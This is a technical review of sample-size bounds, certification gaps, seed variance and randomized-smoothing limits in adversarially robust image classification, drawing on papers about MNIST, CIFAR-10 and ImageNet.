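Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof starts with M examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. They remove one example, build the vote from the other M − 1, and test whether the vote is correct at every allowed perturbation of the removed example. They repeat this for each example and call the number of failures q. Since all examples are independent draws, the removed one serves as a new input, and the average of q/M is the expected robust error of a vote trained on M − 1 examples. They prove that q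 is at most 60 times the VC dimension, however large M is.

Each failure has at least one perturbation at which the vote is wrong, and one of these serves as its witness. Robust empirical risk minimisation returns a classifier for each of the 2^M subsets of the full data. If a subset contains the failed example, its classifier is correct at the witness, because it makes no robust errors on its own training data. Half of all subsets omit the example, and at least half of those must yield a classifier that is wrong at the witness, because the vote is wrong there. So at least a quarter of all the classifiers err at each witness. On average, a classifier therefore errs at a quarter or more of the q witnesses, so at least one classifier in 16 must err at q/5 or more of them.

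Each such error means that the subset lacks the corresponding example. A particular pattern with q/5 or more errors can come only from subsets that all lack the same examples, and these make up at most 1/2^(q/5) of all subsets. To account for one subset in 16, there must be at least 2^(q/5)/16 different patterns. But the VC dimension limits the number of patterns on q points to a polynomial in q, by Sauer's lemma. For VC dimension 1 the limit is q + 1, and 2^(q/5)/16 exceeds it once q reaches 49. The vote therefore fails on at most 48 examples, regardless of M.

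The argument works only if each example has a single perturbation that fools many classifiers. Without the vote, each classifier could fail on a different perturbation of the same example, as in the class with 3,000 inputs.

So far the bound holds only on average over training sets. To make it hold with probability 1 − b, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a vote from the first t examples for each t from M/4 to M − 1, then take a majority of these votes.

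The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. For linear classifiers on 784 pixels, the leave-one-out bound on the expected robust error falls to 1% only with about 4.7 million training images (60 × 785/0.01). A network with 272,000 parameters would need about 1.6 billion if its VC dimension is about as large as its number of parameters. The constant 60 comes from a proof that was kept short, so the true requirement may be much smaller.

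### The remaining cost in training runs

Nobody can train on all 2^M subsets, so both papers also give versions that use a random selection of them. They measure computation by the number of oracle calls. The oracle performs robust empirical risk minimisation on any dataset it is given, so each call is a complete robust training run.

For each run, Montasser draws a random t between M/4 and M − 1, then samples t examples with replacement from the first t. On the order of the dual VC dimension plus ln(1/b) runs are enough. The 2019 algorithm needed on the order of M to the power of the VC dimension, which is 10^30 for M = 1,000 and VC dimension 10. Bagging can also do all the runs in parallel, whereas boosting needs the result of each run before it can start the next. Hanneke and Shaeiri's sampled version takes more computation than Montasser's because it needs a separate set of runs for each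 of the roughly 3M/4 values of t.

The exponential dependence on VC dimension is therefore now in the computation instead of the data. Montasser proves that for every VC dimension, some classes have the largest possible dual VC dimension and need at least that many training runs. At VC dimension 10, for example, 2,046 runs can be too few. With too few runs, the learner's robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 on some distribution, however many samples it has and whatever it does with the returned classifiers.

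The proof uses pairs of points that have opposite correct classes but are given the same class by every classifier the oracle has returned. The classifiers it has not returned do distinguish the two points, but the learner has no access to them and has to guess. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of just three classifiers is optimal. The worst case is not typical, because for many natural classes, including linear classifiers and networks of simple threshold units, the dual VC dimension is at most a polynomial in the VC dimension.

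Even a single call to the oracle is infeasible for real networks. Adversarial training only approximates robust empirical risk minimisation, because it searches for harmful perturbations and may miss some. In principle, one can build the oracle from an ordinary learner. According to Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, the number of calls to that learner grows with the logarithm of the number of allowed perturbations per input, and this growth is unavoidable. If an attacker can change each of 784 brightness values by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are 17^784 allowed perturbations, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 3,200.

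Voting also complicates certification. If more than half of the networks are certified to predict the same class within radius r of x, so is their majority vote. But the vote can be robust at a point where none of the networks is, as the example with three classifiers shows. Certifying each network separately would miss such cases, so a certifier would have to analyse the networks together.

### Distributions on which robustness needs more data

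The 2026 bounds hold for the hardest distribution. On easier distributions, ordinary learning may need very little data while robust learning needs much more.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, consider two classes of inputs with n coordinates, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and each coordinate of an input has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to the order of n^(1/4). This noise can hide the signal in any one coordinate, but the signal adds up over all n, so a single labelled sample is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. The classifier assigns a new input to the sample's class if the angle between the two is less than 90°, and to the other class otherwise.

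The attacker may change every coordinate by up to r. The direction learned from one sample is mostly noise, which the attacker can exploit in all n coordinates at once. Averaging M samples reduces the noise by a factor of √M, and for radii up to 1/4 the classifier becomes robust once M is of the order of r²√n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer samples. With fewer than a constant times r²√n/log n, the expected robust error is almost one half, about the same as guessing.

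The gap in the number of samples needed can be small in practice, even in high dimensions. With n = 10,000 dimensions, a centre whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, noise with standard deviation 5, and r = 0.25, one sample gives an ordinary error below 0.01% but a robust error of about 53%. Averaging two samples reduces the robust error to about 7%, and averaging four reduces it to below 0.1%.

Prach and Lampert construct a much larger gap. In their example, the first n − 1 coordinates of an input are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, so they form a random corner of a hypercube. An arbitrary rule assigns each corner to one of two classes. The sign of the last coordinate gives the class, but the coordinate's size δ is tiny, say 0.001.

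An accurate classifier needs no training data on this distribution, since the sign of the last coordinate always gives the right class. A classifier that rounds the first n − 1 coordinates to 1 or −1 and then applies the rule is robust, because rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. But an attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ, and the learner then has to know the class of that corner. The learner can look it up if the corner was in the training data. Otherwise, the other corners give no information about it, and any prediction is right half the time.

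With M samples, the learner sees at most a fraction M/2^(n−1) of the corners. For M = 2^(n−7), this fraction is 1/64, and robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most about 50.8%. For n = 30, the learner would therefore do barely better than guessing after more than 8 million samples. To reach 99% robust accuracy for n = 30, it must see about 98% of the corners, which takes about 2.1 billion samples. For n = 784, even 10^233 samples would leave it close to guessing.

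Checking a classifier is still easy in this example. A learner that uses the last coordinate gets a fragile classifier, and one that ignores it gets a classifier that is wrong about half the time. Testing either classifier on five new labeled samples would reveal its flaw with a probability of about 97%.

An exponential number of samples is also sufficient under fairly general conditions. Suppose all inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]^n and some classifier makes no robust errors at an ℓ∞ radius called the margin. Prach and Lampert prove that

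37 × (1/margin, rounded up)^n

samples give an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at half the margin. The learner is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the class of the closest training input. Inputs of different classes lie at least two margins apart. If a training input lies within one margin of the new input, it stays the closer one even after a perturbation of half a margin.

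To find out how often there is such a training input, they divide the cube into boxes with sides no longer than the margin. The probability that a new input falls into a box without training data is at most the number of boxes divided by e·M, where M is the number of training samples and e ≈ 2.718. With 37 samples per box, this bound is just under 1%. A margin of 0.3 gives four boxes along each axis, so 37 samples per box amounts to 592 samples for n = 2, 39 million for n = 10, and about 4 × 10^473 for n = 784.

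### How linear and exponential bounds fit together

The lower bound is exponential in n, while the upper bound is linear in the VC dimension, so the two are consistent. In the hypercube example, the learner knows nothing about the rule that assigns the labels, so only a hypothesis class that includes every possible labeling of the corners is sure to contain a robust classifier. The VC dimension of this class equals the number of corners, 2^(n−1), so a sample size proportional to the VC dimension is exponential in n.

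| Setting | Samples for accuracy | Samples for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest distribution for a given class | proportional to the VC dimension | proportional to the VC dimension, with an improper learner |
| Two Gaussian classes | 1 | roughly √n, times a constant that depends on r |
| Hypercube with one tiny feature | 0 | roughly 2^n |

Hanneke and Shaeiri write that robustness does not increase the number of samples needed. This is true when ordinary and robust learning use the same class of classifiers and are compared on their hardest distributions. But accurate learning can often use a far smaller class. For the hypercube, a class containing only the sign of the last coordinate is enough for accuracy, but that classifier is not robust. In the Gaussian example, linear classifiers serve both purposes, and the worst-case bound from their VC dimension of about n exceeds the √n samples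 that robustness requires. This distribution is much easier than the worst case for an ordinary learner, and the attacker takes away part of that advantage.

The VC dimension can also overstate how much data robust learning requires. Suppose an attacker can turn any input into any other. Then only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be robust. If the hypothesis class contains one with no robust error, a single labelled example shows which label it gives, even if the class has infinite VC dimension.

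Learning a robust classifier probably takes far less data for real images than for the hypercube. The classes of real images are not an arbitrary function of the pixels, and Prach and Lampert point out that human vision is both accurate and robust. A set of classifiers much smaller than the set of all possible labelings should therefore contain a robust one, but nobody knows how to describe such a set precisely. Prach and Lampert's experiments on CIFAR-10 also suggest that real photographs have small features that help accuracy but are useless for robustness.

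### Assumptions and weaker goals that reduce the need

The nearest-neighbour theorem requires far fewer samples if the data occupy only a small part of the cube. Its proof needs 37 samples for each box that the data can reach, so if the data reach only a million boxes, 37 million samples are enough, whatever n is. Nearest neighbours may still be impractical. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 behaves like data with about 28 dimensions, and that bringing neighbours to within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10^31 images.

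Knowing how the inputs are built can help even more. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, each matching its class's pattern slightly more often than not. One sample is again enough for accuracy, but the number of samples needed for a robust linear classifier grows almost in proportion to n at a fixed radius. If the classifier first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, however, perturbations smaller than 1 have no effect, and one sample is enough for robustness too. MNIST's images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is easier to achieve on them than on colour photographs.

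For natural photographs, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, look for structure after a pretrained network has turned each image into a shorter list of numbers. If each class of these lists roughly follows a Gaussian distribution, the learner only has to estimate each class's mean, covariance matrix and frequency. With 512 numbers per image and ten classes, that is about 1.3 million quantities, a total that grows with the square of the list's length rather than exponentially. An explicit formula gives the resulting classifier's certified radius, and the guaranteed accuracy declines gradually as the data depart from the Gaussian shape. However, a full count of the samples would also include the data used to pretrain the network.

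Weaker goals can reduce the number of training runs. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) requires robustness only at radius r but compares the learner with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius, (1 + γ)·r. In the realisable case, its method runs robust empirical risk minimisation once, at the larger radius, then gives each input the most common class within distance γr. In the class with 3,000 inputs, this removes the weak spots because isolated points do not affect the majority in a ball.

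The required sample size is proportional to the VC dimension, but also grows with n and log(1/γ). For n = 784 and γ = 0.1, the best such bound before 2026 had an extra factor of roughly 1,900. Montasser's bound doesn't have this factor and doesn't need tolerance, so the advantage of tolerance is now that it requires one training run instead of many. The smoothing step is still essential because Ashtiani and colleagues prove that even with tolerance, proper learners can fail on classes of VC dimension 1.

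A single run is also enough if each input has only a finite number k of allowed perturbations. According to an earlier result that Montasser cites, the sample size then grows by a factor of about log k, which is about 3,200 for the 17^784 perturbations of a digital image. Robust empirical risk minimisation therefore can't fail completely at every sample size with digital images, but it may need thousands of times more data than a vote.

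Unlabelled data can replace some of the labelled data. Ashtiani and colleagues also give a tolerant learner that needs few labelled samples if it has many unlabelled ones. In the hypercube example, the sign of the last coordinate gives the correct class for every unaltered input, so labels are easy to obtain. But the learner still needs inputs from almost every corner, so the number of inputs remains exponential in n.

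## How well do certified results carry over in experiments?

Certificates on training images can be a poor guide to new images. In the clearest measurement, a network earned certificates for 93% of its training images but only 62% of its test images. Small networks with ordinary training on handwritten digits showed no such gap, but the test could have missed a moderate one. Certificates on test images are a better guide to future inputs, but they apply only to the network tested, and retraining with a different random seed can change the result a lot.

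### The gap on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, usually for 3,000 passes through the data. They varied the images with random crops, flips and blanked-out patches. At radius 36/255, a convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images. With 10,000 test images, the test figure could be off by about one percentage point by chance, which is far less than the 31-point gap.

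The gap widened when training left out these variations and used a loss that rewards larger margins. Two networks then achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, one of them even at radius 1, seven times the usual distance. Both did much worse on test images at every radius. Running a certifier only on the training data would have revealed almost none of this problem.

Part of the gap comes from ordinary mistakes, because certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. A similar network by the same team classified 76.8% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 61.7%, so 80% of the correctly classified images had a certificate. For the first network's training images, this share must be at least 93%. If the two networks are comparable, the gap among correctly classified images is 13 to 20 points, compared with 31 points for certified accuracy.

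By contrast, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading Lipschitz networks tended to underfit, meaning that they did not fit even their training data well. The two findings are compatible if they reflect different amounts of training, since Prach and Lampert needed very many passes to fit the training images robustly. Their networks had enough capacity for 50,000 images, but a much larger dataset might still need larger networks.

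### How certified accuracy grows with the training set

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 to measure the effect of training set size. They made proportionally more passes over the smaller subsets, so that every network used the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy on test images. Longer training on the same images helped much less, and its benefit shrank as training went on.

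Certified accuracy also rose with the amount of data on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes). Across the three datasets, the curve is roughly S-shaped. It starts near the accuracy of random guessing, rises by a similar amount with each doubling of the data, and flattens as it approaches 100%.

Prach and Lampert suggest a reason for the steady rise in the middle. Suppose the prediction for a test image depends only on a few similar training images. The next image added to a set of M then has a chance proportional to 1/M of being one of them. From M to 2M, these chances add up to a total roughly proportional to ln 2 for any M, so each doubling improves the classifier by a similar amount. Consistent with this, their networks did better on test images that had a close neighbour in the training data.

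If each doubling of the data adds five points, going from 62% to 90% would take 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 million photographs. The real number is probably higher, because each doubling adds less as the percentage rises.

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of data is the main factor in robust performance, but network design seems to matter more than this suggests. Hu and colleagues achieved 73.2% with LipNeXt without added images, 11 points higher than Prach and Lampert's result. By the same rule, it would take more than two doublings of the data to gain that much.

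### Why certificates generalise worse than predictions

The design of a 1-Lipschitz network does not prevent it from generalising. Prach and Lampert built one architecture that they could train for either ordinary or certified accuracy by changing only the loss. With one setting it reached 93.2% ordinary test accuracy and no certified accuracy, and with another it reached the 76.8% and 61.7% mentioned above.

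The researchers then looked for the cause in the images, using principal components. These are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the data vary along them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it has 3,072 components. They removed some components from all the images and trained new networks on what remained.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy on training images | Certified accuracy on test images |
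|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy with them. The 1-Lipschitz network gets 9%, no better than guessing. The first 16 components vary enough for certificates on the training images (97% without crops and flips), but are little help in classifying new images. With both groups together, ordinary accuracy is 86% and certified accuracy only 35%. Prach and Lampert compare this to their hypercube example with its one tiny feature.

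The comparison is convincing for the very smallest components, but less so for the whole group from 513 onwards. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the variance of a whole image is roughly 190. The components from 513 onwards hold 2% of this variance, which puts two images typically about 2.8 apart. Two images of different classes need to be only 0.28 apart for both to be robust at radius 36/255, so a better training method might improve on the 9% with the same components. The last 1,024 components hold just 0.02% of the variance, which puts two images about 0.28 apart. Robust classification at this radius is close to impossible with those components alone, yet an ordinary network still reached 39% accuracy on them.

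### Generated images as extra training data

Because labeled photographs are limited, researchers have tried to close the gap with artificial images. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added between one and ten million images to the training data of four types of network. The images came from a diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into pictures. It was trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each pass through the data contained as many images as before, but 70% of them were artificial.

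Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 64.4% to 69.05%, a record at the time, for the largest network of the best type. The gain was largest where the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy had been widest. This is clearest for SortNet, a network certified for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The team trained it with and without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting.

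| SortNet, 3,000 passes | Gap in ordinary accuracy before | Certified accuracy before | Best certified accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 4.2 points | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| Without dropout | 12.9 points | 37.4% | 41.7% |

The version without dropout gained more, but most of that gain made up for a lower starting point, and the two versions ended only 0.4 points apart. The relationship between the gap and the gain also held within each type of network, but different types gained different amounts at the same gap, so an engineer can't predict the gain for a new type from the gap alone. The gap is also in ordinary accuracy, and the study does not report how many training images received certificates.

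The extra images helped the record network classify more test images correctly but hardly changed its certified radii. They gave SortNet larger radii on new images.

A million generated images help far less than a million photographs would. They enlarge the training set 21-fold, or 4.4 doublings, so Prach and Lampert's rule would predict a gain of about 22 points. The record network gained only 4.5 points from its first million images, less than the rule gives for a single doubling, probably because the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 photographs. The final version of the study, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), also tested smaller numbers of images and found that gains beyond one million were mostly negligible.

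Later records combined generated images with better networks. The 2024 recipe by Hu, Leino and colleagues reached 78.1%. According to Prach and Lampert, that team filtered the generated images with a model trained on 940 million images, so some information came from outside CIFAR-10. LipNeXt has since reached 81.7%. Both figures are test results. Prach and Lampert's experiments remain the most direct comparison with certificates on training images.

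Brau and colleagues doubt that adding data can keep helping indefinitely. They point to adversarial training, where the best CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. According to a projection from that work, accuracy would plateau at about 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, almost a billion times as many.

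### Safe perturbation sizes on MNIST

Evidence on MNIST suggests the opposite. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured how large a change each image can tolerate, instead of counting certificates at one radius. They tested 12 fully connected networks with ordinary training on the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each correctly classified image, they searched in steps of 0.002 for the largest ℓ∞ change at which a complete verifier could still prove that the prediction stays the same. We call this the image's safe radius. Time-outs or memory errors made the result less precise in only 61 of 2,301 searches.

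Bosman and colleagues compared the safe radii of training and test images with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every radius, this test compares the share of images below it in the two groups, and it uses the largest difference. They found no significant difference for any of the 12 networks, and conclude that the safe radii of training images are enough to judge a network's overall robustness.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test can detect only large differences. With about 98 images in each group, the two shares must differ by about 19 points somewhere before the result is significant at the 5% level. The mean safe radius was lower on test images for ten of the 12 networks and equal for the other two. On average it was about 7% lower. This isn't strong evidence of a gap, because all 12 networks used the same images and the 100 test images may have been slightly harder.

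The result is compatible with the large gap on CIFAR-10. In ten of the 12 MNIST networks, ordinary accuracy on training and test data differed by less than half a point, so there was little overfitting that could have affected robustness. Their training also did nothing to enlarge the margins around the training images specifically, whereas Prach and Lampert's loss rewards larger margins there. Bosman and colleagues also left out misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, leaving them out reduces the gap to between 13 and 20 points, which a test with 100 images per group could easily miss.

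Training did have some effect on the safe radii at the MNIST training images. If one network has a large safe radius at an image, another network tends to have one there too. The average correlation between networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

The team also examined adversarially trained MNIST networks and again found no significant difference. However, a sample of 100 can establish little about the least robust images. In one network, the smallest safe radius was 0.077 among training images and 0.017 among test images. In another, the training images had the smaller minimum, at 0.059 compared with 0.137 for the test images. The failure rate at a small radius depends on these rare images, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not very sensitive to them.

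Complete verification required too much computation to give a clear answer for CIFAR-10. In one fully connected network, the verifier returned no result for 30% of the test images after ordinary training and for up to 62% after adversarial training. Bosman and colleagues therefore excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from the comparison.

They also found that the safe radii of 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. They suggest using this distribution to reason about unseen images without verifying many of them. Using it to estimate rare failures would be risky. One network's training images had a mean safe radius of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal distribution with these values puts fewer than one image in a million below 0.005. Yet the search gave a radius below 0.005 for at least one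 of 95 training images and at least one of 97 test images, although an unfinished verification could also produce such a low value. When the team increased the sample to 400 images for some networks, the statistical test rejected the log-normal distribution. They think the test is too strict with large samples, but the larger sample may also have revealed a real mismatch.

A distribution of safe radii is more informative than the share of inputs certified at a single radius, because which of two networks is more robust can depend on the radius. At a radius of 0.012, one MNIST network was robust on all of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

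### Ten random seeds

The choice of radius also matters in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), by Minh Le and Phuong Cao. A random seed determines a network's starting parameters and other random parts of training. Le and Cao trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They trained ten more to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars, which they reduced to 28 by 28 grey pixels. They ran the verifier on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with a limit of five minutes per image.

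On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the networks received certificates for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart, but the standard deviation of their ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. On the Mars images, the standard deviation of the certified share was 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

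The contrast with ordinary accuracy arises partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a fixed test accuracy, which kept the accuracies close together without constraining robustness. The radius of 0.007 also lies where the certified share falls most steeply, from an average of 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or roughly 15%, in the networks' typical safe radius. Some of the variation may also reflect how quickly the verifier finished, since images on which it timed out did not count as certified.

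Le and Cao compare their figures with improvements of up to 9.85 points in 11 papers on certified robustness. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing without error estimates. Reporting results for several seeds is good advice, but their networks had ordinary training, while those in the papers were mostly trained for certification. Altstidl and colleagues found that, for networks trained for certification, changing the seed or slightly adjusting the settings can improve certified accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point. That is still enough to cast doubt on small improvements, but not on an improvement of eight points.

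### Does a lucky seed stay lucky?

An engineer might train ten networks with different seeds and keep the one with the most certificates. To test whether that network's advantage would hold on other images, Le and Cao split the 100 test images into two halves of 50 and measured the correlation between the networks' certified shares on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but only 0.311 on the Mars images. They conclude that a seed's advantage may not carry over to new data.

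However, a half contains only 50 images, so the standard error of a certified share is up to 7 points. Whether this noise hides the ranking depends on how much the networks really differ. Suppose their true certified shares have a standard deviation of s, and the limited number of images adds noise with standard deviation e to each half. The expected results are

correlation between halves = s²/(s² + e²),

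standard deviation over all 100 images = √(s² + e²/2).

Le and Cao report both quantities on the left, so we can solve for s and e if we assume that the two halves are equally noisy.

| Dataset and radius | Standard deviation over 100 images | Correlation between halves | Estimated real differences (s) | Estimated noise in each half (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 22.3 points | 0.989 | 22.2 points | 2.3 points |
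| MNIST, 0.007 | 28.9 points | 0.986 | 28.8 points | 3.4 points |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 20.5 points | 0.966 | 20.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 6.0 points | 0.834 | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Mars, 0.0006 | 5.9 points | 0.311 | 4.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 11.8 points | 0.733 | 10.9 points | 6.6 points |

On MNIST, the real differences are so large that 50 images are enough to rank the networks. On Mars at radius 0.0006, the networks differ by about 4 points and the noise is about 6 points. Ordinary sampling error at that certified share would be 6.9 points, so the low correlation needs no further explanation. (The estimated noise can be smaller than this, because all ten networks face the same images. If one half is unusually hard, it lowers all ten shares together and does not change the correlation.)

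The correlation of 0.311 is very uncertain. With ten networks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. It is also the lowest of six correlations for the Mars images. The highest, for the same networks at another radius, is 0.834.

The ranking would become more reliable with larger halves. If the estimates for radius 0.0006 are right, two sets of about 1,000 Mars images each would give a correlation of 0.9. More test data would show which networks are better. Le and Cao expect it to do little about the variation between seeds, and they are right in the sense that it would not make the networks more alike.

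Choosing the best seed still makes a network look better than it is. If the shares follow a bell curve, the best of ten Mars networks would be about 9 points above average on the 100 images used to choose it, but only about 4 points above average on new images. On MNIST, the best network would keep almost all of its lead.

None of these correlations measures whether the certified share carries over. All ten networks could lose 20 points on new images and keep the same order, which would give a correlation of 1. But ten equally robust networks would show a correlation near zero even if each network's certified share were the same on every large sample.

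## Can each new input be certified when it arrives?

Each new input can be certified when it arrives if the certifier is fast enough. A system can run the certifier on every input and abstain when the certifier finds no certificate. Each answer then comes with a proof for that input, so no guarantee has to carry over from older data. How often the system abstains still depends on the data distribution.

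### Certifying in training, in evaluation and in use

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three stages at which engineers use certifiers. In certified training, the certifier is usually part of the loss, so it has to be differentiable and fast enough to run on thousands of batches. In evaluation, engineers run it on a held-out dataset to measure certified accuracy. A slow certifier is acceptable here, but each image it times out on lowers the score. In use, the system certifies each input as it arrives, and either rejects those that fail or passes them to a person.

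Only certifying each input when it arrives gives a guarantee for a particular future input. Suppose an attacker can change an input x by at most r, and the system receives the altered version x′. If the certifier proves that the network is robust at x′ with radius r, the original x lies inside the certified ball, so the network gives both the same class. The system can certify x′ without knowing x. When the allowed changes are not symmetric, the system has to certify against the reverse change. For example, Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that if an attacker can insert words into a text, the certificate for the received text must cover deletions.

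In the cube construction, certifying each input on arrival turns the hidden failure into a refusal, because no sound certifier gives the moved vertex a positive radius. Shifting the vertex by less than r before submitting it doesn't help an attacker, since the shifted input still has an input of the other class within r. A system that certifies in use therefore doesn't need the exponentially large datasets that Bastounis and colleagues call for. An engineer can estimate the refusal rate from fresh samples, which don't need labels, with the same formulas used for the failure rate.

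Refusals are common with current networks. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 73.2% at radius 36/255 and would refuse between 11.8% and 26.8% of the test images. The lower figure counts only the images that it classifies correctly without a certificate. The upper figure also includes all the misclassified images, some of which may have certificates.

Some of these refusals are unnecessary, because an incomplete certifier also rejects inputs at which the network is robust. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2023 result by their coauthor Klas Leino that limits this concern. If the classes lie at least 2r apart, there is always an accurate and robust classifier for which the simple Lipschitz check gives the exact distance to the boundary. However, a ReLU network needs more capacity to approximate such a classifier than it needs just to be robust.

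An attacker can also try to make the system abstain. The earlier photograph with scores of 0.70 and 0.45 has a certified radius of 0.177. A change of length r = 0.141 can reduce this to 0.036, which is below r, so the system abstains. An input needs a certified radius of at least 2r, or 0.282 here, to guarantee an answer under attack. Because an attacker can force the system to abstain, abstaining is safe only if the system has a safe fallback, and a car in moving traffic may not have one.

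### The cost per input

A Lipschitz network needs a single pass, because the scores that determine the prediction also determine the certified radius.

Randomized smoothing takes far more computation. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues use 50 noisy copies of each image to choose the class and another 1,950 to certify it. For a vision transformer, they use 10,000 copies. The copies can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images to save time.

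Using fewer copies lowers the radius that smoothing can certify. If the classifier assigns all N copies the same class, the true probability of that class is at least 0.001^(1/N), with 99.9% confidence. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.0015 for 10 copies, 0.75 for 100, and 1.35 for 2,000. Real votes are often split, so the radius is usually smaller.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each input separately, so a million inputs could produce up to about 1,000 false certificates. To keep the chance of any false certificate in a million uses below 1%, the error probability per input has to be 10^−8. With a unanimous vote, this takes only about 2.7 times as many copies for the same radius, because the number of copies grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. Ruling out failures by testing in advance instead takes fresh samples in proportion to the number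 of uses.

Exact verification can take minutes and may not finish. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which leading tools took up to five minutes per input and solved at most 80% of the problems for a small adversarially trained network. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on a 32-core server with a limit of six minutes per problem. On 90 problems for fully connected MNIST networks, the best verifier solved 47 and took an average of 163 seconds, including the problems it failed to finish. On 30 problems for small convolutional networks, the verifiers each solved between 3 and 20.

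Mangal and colleagues conclude that only Lipschitz certifiers are fast enough to use, and that engineers should train the network with such a certifier in mind. Their argument is convincing for a video camera, which may produce 30 images a second, but a hospital that analyses a few hundred scans a day could probably run 2,000 passes on each.

### Why smoothing struggles with changes to every pixel

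Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius. An attacker who changes each of the n numbers in an input by r produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length r√n. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore the ℓ2 radius divided by √n, which becomes very small for large images.

Other kinds of noise can't improve on this by much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent for each number, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution and standard deviation σ. If the winning class receives a share p of the vote and there are two classes, they prove that

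certified ℓ∞ radius ≤ σ / √(2n(1 − p)).

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the n numbers. Noise gives this sum a standard deviation of σ√n, while an attack that changes every number by r shifts it by r·n. The shift therefore grows faster with n than the noise meant to hide it. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the shift is a fifth of a standard deviation when n is 100 and two standard deviations when n is 10,000.

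The following table uses p = 0.9 and pixel values between 0 and 1. A common attack size in the literature is 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Images | n | Certified ℓ∞ radius with Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Upper limit for any independent noise, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian σ needed for a radius of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 1.36 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.0017 | 0.0029 | 9.5 |

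On ImageNet, the certified change is less than half a brightness step per pixel. Certifying a change of 8/255 per pixel would require adding noise with a standard deviation more than nine times the whole brightness range, and no classifier could recognise much in the resulting image.

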